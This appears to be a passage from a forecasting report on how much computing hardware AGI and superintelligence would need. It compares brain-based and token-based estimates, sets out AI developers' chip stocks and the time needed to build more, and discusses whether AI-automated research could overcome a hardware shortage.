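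Forecasters can also measure what training achieves without comparing it to a brain. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He argues that most of modern AI's abilities come from training better predictors, and he published OpenAI's measurements to start the practice.

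Cotra, who now works at METR, analysed those measurements with Denain and Cunningham in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They report that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The faster trend covers less than a year, and OpenAI drew the test text from its own code, so progress on other kinds of text may differ. Perplexity alone also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Still, an acceleration this large is hard to reconcile with a forecast in which progress simply follows steady growth in compute.

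### Why training a brain looks so cheap

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as the engineer's brain then uses in a year. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had suggested that the same ratio for AI might be "several hundred million". That is roughly ten million times higher, and Byrnes had no great explanation for the difference.

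Karnofsky was probably extrapolating to future models, and the difference is smaller for present ones. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token and running takes 2, so training on D tokens uses as much compute as writing 3D tokens. A model trained on 10^13 tokens could therefore write 3 × 10^13 tokens with the compute used to train it. One copy writing without pause at 8.3 tokens a second, Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought, would take about 115,000 years to do so. The ratio of training compute to the compute for a year of running is thus about 115,000 for the model and 20 for the brain, a difference of nearly four orders of magnitude. The difference grows as developers train on more tokens, which helps to explain how an extrapolation could reach seven orders of magnitude.

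A system can have a low ratio because it takes little compute to train or because it takes a lot to run. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses 200 to 1,200 times as much compute as a copy of GPT-5 at the same speed of thought, which accounts for most of the difference between their ratios. A model of GPT-5's estimated size would need only 5 to 30 times as much compute to learn from 10^13 tokens as the brain uses in its first twenty years. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s instead, the model would need 500 to 3,000 times as much.

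The human brain may be so large for the amount of training it gets because lifespan limited how long early humans could take to grow up. Byrnes attributes this idea to Carl Shulman. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best model by using about 20 training tokens per parameter, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. If the brain's 10^14 synapses were parameters, it would need 2 × 10^15 tokens to match that ratio, or more than seven million years of experience at 8.3 tokens a second.

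On this account, the human brain is a very large network whose training stops early, and building AI the same way wouldn't save much compute. A developer could train a larger model on less text, but every copy would need more compute to run, and training might take just as much.

Byrnes sees some truth in the lifespan story but doubts that it is most of the explanation. The cortex probably learns too differently from a language model for the same scaling rule to apply. People's skills also tend to level off, which would be odd if their brains had room for millions of years of further learning.

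He also thinks the brain stores much less than its synapse count suggests. He first guessed at most 10^11 bits, then raised this to about 10^12 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At 16 bits per parameter, 10^12 bits would fill about 60 billion parameters, and training them by the DeepMind rule would take roughly 5,000 years of experience. That is still far longer than a human life, but it leaves a much smaller gap for lifespan to explain.

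Byrnes's later corrections give another possible reason for the brain's size. A network with far more capacity than it needs to store its knowledge can keep track of many unlikely hypotheses until the evidence favours one. He thinks this may be why training a big model and then compressing it works better than training a small one from the start. If so, larger models could help developers who are short of text, but would use more compute per token.

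If the brain has a better learning algorithm, matching it would save the most compute. A developer who could reproduce twenty years of human learning with as much compute as the brain uses would need about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the middle estimate, around 1/800 of the compute used to train Grok 4. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at a third of their rated speed could do that much computation in about five hours. The learning might take longer in practice, because a child learns in sequence and the algorithm might be hard to split across so many chips.

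Byrnes expects AGI to need even less compute, since he considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit for running one. One high-end gaming graphics card from 2022 nearly reaches that speed. He points out that if such an AGI could also learn at the brain's ratio of 20, people could train it from scratch on ordinary hardware that nobody could trace. No developer has demonstrated learning this efficient in a system with a language model's range of abilities, so for now the brain is the only evidence that it is possible.

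If the brain's advantage comes from evolution, the amount of compute developers could save depends on how hard it is to rediscover what evolution found. Byrnes believes a small team could work out the important parts by trial and error, in which case training with little compute might follow soon after the right idea. He rejects the view that evolution built in a great deal of intricate machinery, perhaps equivalent to learning over millions of lifetimes. If that view is right, developers would need a long, compute-intensive search before they could train a model with little compute.

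## The hardware superintelligence would need and the hardware developers have

Outsiders can estimate how much hardware the leading developers have to within a factor of about two. Estimates of how much a superintelligence would need differ by a factor of thousands. People also differ in whether they mean the hardware to train the system, to run one copy of it, or to run enough copies to matter.

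### What developers have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best public estimates of AI developers' hardware. It covers five American developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
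| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Developers use many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI measures their computing power in H100s. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026).

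OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet over several years. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. For the others, Epoch AI relied more on financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. The interval for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI.

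The table counts the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, roughly three times what DeepMind uses. The five developers together used about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million, so most AI chips were probably used for something other than frontier AI.

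Nobody seems to have published comparable estimates for 2026, but the stocks are almost certainly larger now. Epoch AI says OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Some capacity has also shifted between companies, since SpaceX now rents chips to Anthropic and Google.

### Two ways of turning chips into minds

The older way to estimate how many minds a stock of chips could run is to divide its computing power by that of a brain. In the autumn of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 480,000 of them to run models. At realistic efficiency, those 480,000 could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, Carlsmith's middle estimate, that is enough for about 100,000 brains.

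Epoch AI preferred to count tokens, and estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways. First, it divided OpenAI's compute for running models by GPT-5's compute per token, which gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, it used usage figures. ChatGPT sent perhaps 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at an assumed 4,000 tokens each. Epoch AI added a quarter for developers who use the models through their own software, bringing the total to about 20 trillion. Its combined median estimate was 19 trillion.

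Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens equal a day of human work. At the speed of human thought, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal that of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of METR's software tasks, and by that standard the output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

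Epoch AI describes the brain count as around 500 times smaller than the number of digital workers, but its own figures of 100,000 brains and 7 million workers give a ratio of about 70 (or about 60 without rounding the number of brains). A factor of three arises because the brain count assumes that every simulated brain runs day and night, while a digital worker does eight hours' work a day, like an employee. The remaining factor of about 20 arises because GPT-5 does an hour of the same work with about a twentieth of the arithmetic in the middle estimate for the brain. If the brain needed only 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's plausible range, the two methods would agree.

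The two methods therefore give different estimates of the computing power a mind needs, and neither establishes how much a superintelligent one would need. The token method measures GPT-5 only on work that GPT-5 can do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with it. The brain method covers everything a person can do, but it assumes that an AI would need as much computing power as a brain.

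Both counts leave out the chips that OpenAI uses for research and training, which it could use to run copies of an AI if it had one worth copying. If it had used all 1.74 million of its H100-equivalents to run copies at the end of 2025, with the same efficiency, it would have had about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s of useful computing power. That is enough for 420,000 brains or 25 million digital workers.

### How much one copy would need

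Byrnes gives one of the lowest estimates that anyone has argued for in detail. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he put a 75% probability on the claim that a single gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He counts a system as human-level only if it can invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could.

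Byrnes starts from the number of spikes that arrive at the brain's synapses each second, for which Carlsmith gives a range. He takes the lower part of it, 10^13 to 10^14, and allows one FLOP per spike, which gives an upper limit of 10^14 FLOP/s. The card nearly reaches that limit. He thinks the true requirement is much lower, because a programmer who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a computer without simulating neurons.

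Byrnes compares this with reproducing a game console on a PC. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer who wanted to reproduce its behaviour perfectly found that 3 gigahertz, a thousand times as fast, was barely enough. But in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, with programs that reproduced the console only roughly. The perfect copy needed a processor over 100 times as fast as the rough one did, and Byrnes guesses that simulating neurons wastes computation on a similar scale.

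Memory is the weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that a brain stores 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second. His revised estimate was 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card can hold and which it could read only ten times a second. He kept his probabilities anyway. He had already argued that most of what a person knows is not in use at any moment, so an AGI may not need to read its whole memory for every thought. This is plausible, but it makes his claim depend on the design of an algorithm that nobody has.

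Byrnes is also estimating the hardware needed for a mature system, some three years after people generally know how to build such an AGI. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wouldn't be surprised if people could one day run AGI even on a home computer from 1995, but thinks it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to work out how. A first developer who is short of hardware can't wait that long. Byrnes replies that the first AGI may not need a giant cluster either, because researchers do most of their tinkering on small clusters and might find a much more efficient method there.

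In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects that language models will never become superintelligent and that somebody will eventually discover a different kind of AI that learns more as a brain does. He thinks a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train it as well as run it. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about two years, and the world would already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level copies. That number fits his other estimates, since 15 million H100s could run 150 million copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each.

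If Byrnes is right, every developer would have enough hardware, and so would tens of thousands of other people. But he estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead to superintelligence. Even if an AI can learn as efficiently as a brain, the first one people build may not. Byrnes says that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers might miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with vastly more compute.

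Some forecasters expect much higher requirements. When Byrnes wrote in 2023, 108 people had answered a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about how much compute a human-level AI would need five years after its first demonstration. Their median was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, equal to 300 H100s at full speed. Byrnes suspects the forecasters were imagining a very large language model without any important new ideas.

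*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might affect the economy, gives an estimate lower than Metaculus's but above the middle estimate for the brain. It assigns each kind of work a minimum amount of compute. The easiest work needs 10^15 FLOP a year, roughly what an early program needed to read 20 printed characters a second. The hardest needs a billion times as much, 10^24 FLOP a year or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The modellers started from a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, which performs 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and raised this about thirtyfold because they consider the brain highly efficient. They regard the result as uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction.

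In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, and each copy needs relatively little computing power. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) works out the hardware behind the scenario. In its summary, the leading company runs about a million superintelligent copies that think 50 times as fast as people and use only 6% of its compute. The detailed table lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second, which is also about 50 times the speed of human thought by Epoch AI's measure.

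Each copy in that table has 2 trillion parameters, so it uses 4 × 10^12 FLOP per token. At human speed it would need 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a thirtieth of the middle brain estimate. Dean assumes that AI researchers will have made the software so much more efficient that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming much more capable. He says this part of the forecast depends heavily on the scenario.

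His estimate of 600,000 copies is also a little high. Running that many at that speed would take about 10^21 FLOP/s, or half the peak 8-bit performance of the million H100-equivalents he allots to them. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5% to 30% of their peak, in which case these would still run roughly 60,000 to 360,000 copies.

The table below lists each estimate and the number of copies that all of OpenAI's hardware could have run at the end of 2025, based on the 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s calculated above.

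| Estimate | One copy at human speed | Copies on OpenAI's stock |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in *AI 2027* | 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 13 million |
| Upper limit for AGI (Byrnes) | 10^14 FLOP/s | 4 million |
| Middle estimate for the brain (Carlsmith) | 10^15 FLOP/s | 420,000 |
| Hardest tasks in *GATE* | 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 13,000 |
| Human-level AI (Metaculus median, 2023) | 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 1,400 |

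Only the top row is about superintelligence, and none of the rows includes the memory that a large model takes up. Still, even at the highest estimate, which is about 10,000 times the lowest, OpenAI could have run more than a thousand copies.

The developer can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. Dean gives the example of 1,000 future specialised chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters. If each chip holds all the parameters and handles 440 conversations at once, the chips run 440,000 copies of the model at 45 tokens a second each. If each group of ten chips shares one set of parameters and handles only ten conversations, the chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls by a factor of about 15. A developer who wants a few very fast copies therefore needs more hardware for the same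 total output.

### Systems that have to think for a long time

These counts assume that a copy does a day's work with roughly a day's worth of thought. The first AIs to reach a new level of ability may need far more. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers what happens if much of the progress in AI comes from longer reasoning. He cites research suggesting that using ten times as much compute on a task often helps about as much as using three to ten times as much in the first stage of training.

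A larger training run makes the model better at everything and is paid for once, whereas longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. Ord points out that if the system needs 100 times as much reasoning per task, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The developer could instead run the same number of copies, but each would take 100 times as long per task and might be slower than a person.

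The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 does an hour of software work for $1 to $10, while an engineer might earn $50 to $100 for the same hour. A system that needed 100 times as many tokens at the same price would cost $100 to $1,000, and OpenAI's hardware could then do the work of about 250,000 people rather than 25 million. Ord sees some benefit in such high costs, because researchers could study these systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they transformed society.

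This is the best reason to expect a developer to be short of hardware just after a breakthrough, but it has limits. Longer reasoning helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving beyond a certain point. That point can be high, since OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Ord also wrote after unnamed employees of the leading companies had reported disappointing results from larger training runs. Training compute has kept growing since, so developers have not had to rely on longer reasoning alone.

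Developers can also train a model to reproduce the results of long reasoning with less computation. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself. For each move, the program used its neural network thousands of times to search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the move chosen by the search, and repeated the process with the improved network. After each round, the program needed much less search to find moves that had previously taken a long one. If this works as well for general reasoning, a superintelligence might need a very large amount of computing power only for a short time.

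### The argument from overhang

Some people have seen a hardware shortage as something to aim for. If the smartest AI always needs a large share of the world's chips, no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of copies, and society has time to adapt. Sandberg's hardware overhang, in which there are enough spare chips to run many copies, would remove that protection. As Byrnes notes, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the transition slower, because the overhang would be smaller.

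If Anyone Builds It objects that an AI that needed a significant share of the world's hardware might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster AIs could follow soon after. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there should be a lot of room to improve efficiency. The site also points out that Altman later built far more hardware, which enlarges the overhang he said he wanted to avoid.

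Byrnes thinks it is too late for the argument because the world already has more than enough chips. His conclusion follows from his low estimate, but most of the higher estimates support it too. *GATE*'s figure for the hardest tasks is thirty times the middle brain estimate, and even at that figure a single company could have run thousands of copies in 2025.

### How much headroom would prevent a delay

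Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a way to calculate how long a hardware shortage would last. In his model, AI speeds up AI research while further progress gets steadily harder. He considers a case in which the software would reach AGI after 12.9 years and superintelligence 11.8 years later, and asks whether the hardware would be ready.

He measures hardware headroom, the available compute divided by what one system needs, at the moment when the software reaches AGI. Superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI in this example, and the available compute grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, about 28% annually. The time from the software's AGI date until there is enough hardware for superintelligence is then

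ln(100 / headroom) / 0.25 years.

With a headroom of 8, the hardware for superintelligence is ready in 10.1 years, before the software, so there is no delay. With a headroom of 2, the hardware takes 15.6 years, and superintelligence comes 3.8 years late. With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough hardware even for AGI, so AGI comes 1.2 years late and superintelligence 7.7 years late. Burtsev plots the delays but doesn't list them, so these figures are calculated from his equations. He stresses that the hundredfold requirement and the growth rate are illustrations, not estimates.

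The delay is sensitive to how much more compute superintelligence needs than AGI. If it needed only ten times as much, a headroom of 2 would cause no delay. The delay depends just as much on how fast the software improves, because hardware can only hold back progress that would otherwise have been faster. In Burtsev's fastest case, the software goes from AGI to superintelligence in 0.45 years. Hardware would then delay superintelligence by 9.7 years even with a headroom of 8, or by 1.4 years if compute grew fourfold annually, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025.

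Hardware could therefore delay superintelligence only if the headroom were small, and the delay would be longest when the software improved fastest. The estimates above imply a very large headroom, and the last column of the table gives OpenAI's for each estimate. OpenAI's headroom would be 2 if a single AGI used 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the middle brain estimate. Even if AGI needed the Metaculus figure and superintelligence needed a hundred times as much, OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 could have run 14 copies of a superintelligence.

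A developer that could build a superintelligence would almost certainly have enough hardware to run it, even accounting for memory. If AGI needed as many parameters as the brain has synapses, one copy would need 2,500 H100s to hold it. OpenAI's stock of chips would be about 700 times that requirement, and still about 7 times the requirement for a superintelligence that needed 100 times as many chips.

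### Training it, and running enough copies

A shortage is more likely in training. The chips that trained GPT-6 Astra were equal to about 250,000 H100s, a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If training superintelligence took 100 times Astra's estimated 7 × 10^26 FLOP, all of OpenAI's chips, running at a third of their rated speed, would take nearly four years. *GATE* puts the requirement far higher, at about 3 × 10^36 FLOP for an AI that can do all the work people do, which would take the same chips around 170 million years. That FLOP estimate comes from Cotra's 2020 report, some of whose assumptions now look too pessimistic, and better software would reduce it.

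This kind of shortage delays the first superintelligence but, unlike the one in step 3 of the argument, doesn't leave the developer short of hardware once it has one. A developer that did the hundredfold training run in 100 days would need about 24 million H100-equivalents. After training, those chips could run about 180,000 copies, even at *GATE*'s figure for the hardest tasks.

Whether a developer could run enough copies depends on what it wants them to do. For AI research, it probably could. Epoch AI guesses that the frontier AI companies employ on the order of 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. OpenAI's 2025 stock of hardware could have run more copies than that on every estimate in the table except the Metaculus one, and the copies could work around the clock.

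*GATE* starts with 3.6 billion human workers in the world economy, while the most generous row of the table has 13 million copies, or one for every 280 workers. A copy that worked day and night would do about three times as much as a human working normal hours, but a developer would still need far more chips to take over most of the world's work. Each copy of a superintelligence might do the work of many people, however, and nobody knows how many copies it would take to outwit a government or dominate an industry.

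AI researchers would need hardware for their experiments as well as hardware to run on. In his forecast, Dean allots only 6% of the company's compute to running them, because a larger share would leave too little for experiments. By the end of 2027, he has 35% going to experiments, 22% to generating training data and 20% to training runs. He expects compute for experiments to become an increasingly important bottleneck as AIs take over the research. A company with a million AI researchers could therefore still lack the chips to test all their ideas.

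## How quickly a hardware shortage could be overcome

A developer short of chips can rent some from other companies, wait for manufacturers and builders to supply more, or improve its software to do more with the chips it has. Renting is the fastest option but also the first to run out.

### Renting chips from other companies

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of them, and the five largest developers together probably used less than half.

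If OpenAI had rented every other AI chip in operation, it would have had seven to nine times as much computing power as it did. If the other four large developers had kept their own chips, it would have had four to seven times as much. In theory, renting could therefore cover a threefold shortage but not a tenfold one.

In practice a developer would get less. Cloud companies have promised much of their capacity to other customers in long-term contracts. Google and Meta also need many of their chips to choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI thinks this use could easily add tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta's revenue. Large customers also push up the price. Renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30% more in May 2026 than at the start of the year, and Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

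Still, a developer with money can get more computing power quickly. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Its total spending on compute reportedly doubled in a single quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, though prices had also risen, so the money bought somewhat less than twice as many chips.

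### Building more

A developer that wants to expand its computing power beyond a certain point needs chips and buildings that don't exist yet. Epoch AI has used figures from mid-2025 to estimate how long developers wait for different amounts of hardware.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
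| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Data centre construction times vary widely. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. Much of the wait for a new chip factory is for equipment from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. The chipmaker then has to install it and learn to make chips with few defects.

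Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in a computing cluster's scale adds about a year to the wait for it, so Epoch AI expected growth to slow soon. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the company could have paid for a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI thought the longer waits would delay the cluster until about 2035.

The slowdown hasn't appeared so far. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI's data centres to draw 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, roughly three times as much as a year earlier.

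These figures are consistent with the table because the chips that reached OpenAI in 2025 came from projects that began earlier. A developer that suddenly runs short of hardware will still receive what it has already ordered, so its hardware will keep growing at roughly the usual rate. Spending more to build faster will add little for the first year or two.

The usual fourfold annual growth can't last indefinitely either. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled. If Anthropic and OpenAI started with 20% of the total and their stock kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026. To sustain fourfold growth, they would have to more than double that spending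 every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

Local opposition is another obstacle. It led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

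### The length of a delay

If a developer's computing power grows by a steady factor each year, the time it needs to overcome a shortage is

delay in years = ln(shortage) / ln(yearly growth).

The shortage is the compute the developer needs divided by the compute it has. The delay in years is the natural logarithm of the shortage divided by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the developer's compute grows each year. For a tenfold shortage and fourfold yearly growth, the delay is 2.30 / 1.39 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months. Burtsev's model of delays uses the same relation, with growth written as a continuous rate.

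Better software reduces the compute the developer needs, which has the same effect as faster hardware growth. If the requirement falls to a third each year while hardware quadruples, the gap shrinks by a factor of 12 a year, and the tenfold shortage lasts about 11 months. The table gives the delay in months for other cases.

| Shortage | Hardware grows 3× a year | Hardware 4× | Hardware 4×, software 3× | Hardware 4×, software 10× |
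|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 10-fold | 25 | 20 | 11 | 7 |
| 100-fold | 50 | 40 | 22 | 15 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a hundredfold shortage lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one. The previous section's estimates of how much compute a superintelligence needs differ by a factor of 10,000, but the delays they imply differ by much less. Even a hundredfold shortage would end in less than two years if hardware and software both improved at a fairly ordinary pace.

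### How fast software improves

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. "Effective compute" is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. Cunningham and colleagues have collected the main estimates of the gain, which range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from better software at threefold a year, counting only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold also include reinforcement learning and other training after that stage, so the estimates differ partly because they count different things as software.

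The gain also depends on model size. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining efficiency had grown about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. As another check, the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

All such estimates share the weakness that nobody can observe software progress directly. Researchers work out how much better models became, subtract what the extra compute would explain, and credit software with the rest. Underestimating a model's training compute by half therefore doubles the estimated software gain. Developers of the leading models have published little about training compute since 2024, so the recent figures are the least certain. The gain credited to software also includes the effect of better training data, which the researcher Beren Millidge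 argues accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

If software improvements work best on large models, as Gundlach and colleagues' finding suggests, some may do little to make up for a shortage of chips, because a developer needs chips to train large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either software quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If a developer's compute stopped growing, better software would raise ability only until software quality equaled training compute.

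They don't think this settles the matter, because developers may have found methods that suit large models only because they were building large models. If chips had been scarce, developers might have looked for methods that need fewer of them. But the columns of the table that include software assume that the two kinds of progress are independent. Those columns also apply most directly to a shortage of training compute, which is what the estimates measure.

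### Could AI researchers do it without more chips?

Software might improve much faster if AI systems took over the research. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, the research group Forethought considers what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers but the hardware stayed the same. It thinks AI could plausibly keep improving its own software faster and faster, which it calls a software intelligence explosion. In that case, a chip shortage might not slow AI progress for long.

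The main objection is that researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Epoch AI put this objection in economists' terms, and Tom Davidson, one of the Forethought report's two authors, replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Both sides use the "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) production function, a standard formula for how two inputs combine:

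Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K the compute for experiments and L the amount of research labour. Each equals 1 today. The parameter a sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and Davidson weights them equally by setting it to 0.5. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, both are essential.

Suppose K stays at 1 and L grows without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.5, progress can therefore never be more than four times as fast as today, however many researchers there are or how clever they are. At ρ = −0.2, the limit is 32 times. The middle column of the table, calculated from the same formula, shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in research labour.

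| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 2× |
| −0.5 | 3.8× | 4× |
| −0.4 | 4.9× | 6× |
| −0.2 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 32× | No limit |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries lie between −1.2 and −0.15. Epoch AI used a study of American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't tell where the "tenfold" came from. But with ρ at −0.4, the formula limits progress to about six times its present speed, and the speed would fall below that as ideas became harder to find.

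Progress might still speed up enough to end a hardware shortage, even under a limit that rules out an intelligence explosion. In the sceptics' formula, with ρ = −0.5, a thousandfold increase in research labour makes progress 3.8 times as fast. Software that normally improves threefold a year would then improve about 60-fold (3^3.8). If hardware also quadrupled each year, a tenfold shortage would last five months rather than 11. This calculation leaves out diminishing returns and the three months or so it takes to train a new model. The AI researchers would also have to run on the same scarce chips. Even so, the formula allows a considerably shorter delay than the ordinary rate of progress.

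#### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives several reasons to think factories are a poor guide to AI research. The studies cover businesses whose ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas a software explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher in the company were as good as the best one rather than the typical one.

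Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero when they cover longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggests that this is because businesses need time to find production methods that suit a new balance of labour and capital. Davidson points out that AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Davidson also disputes that compute is the right input to hold fixed, because researchers need experiments. If better software halves the compute an experiment takes, the same chips can run twice as many. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that these grow as fast as the models do. Davidson replies that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. That supply can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress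 in algorithms has not slowed.

This is probably his strongest point. The number of AI researchers grew rapidly in the same period, and their extra work may have made up for the missing experiments. But if it did, labour was replacing experiments, as Davidson says it can.

His argument from the maximum speed is weaker. He finds it implausible that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and rather implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold, so he infers that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. His views draw on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as running smaller experiments and stopping failures early. But these views are still guesses about the point in dispute, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

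Despite these replies, Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%, defined as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware. He expects compute to become a serious constraint eventually, but only after a lot of progress.

#### Evidence from AI companies

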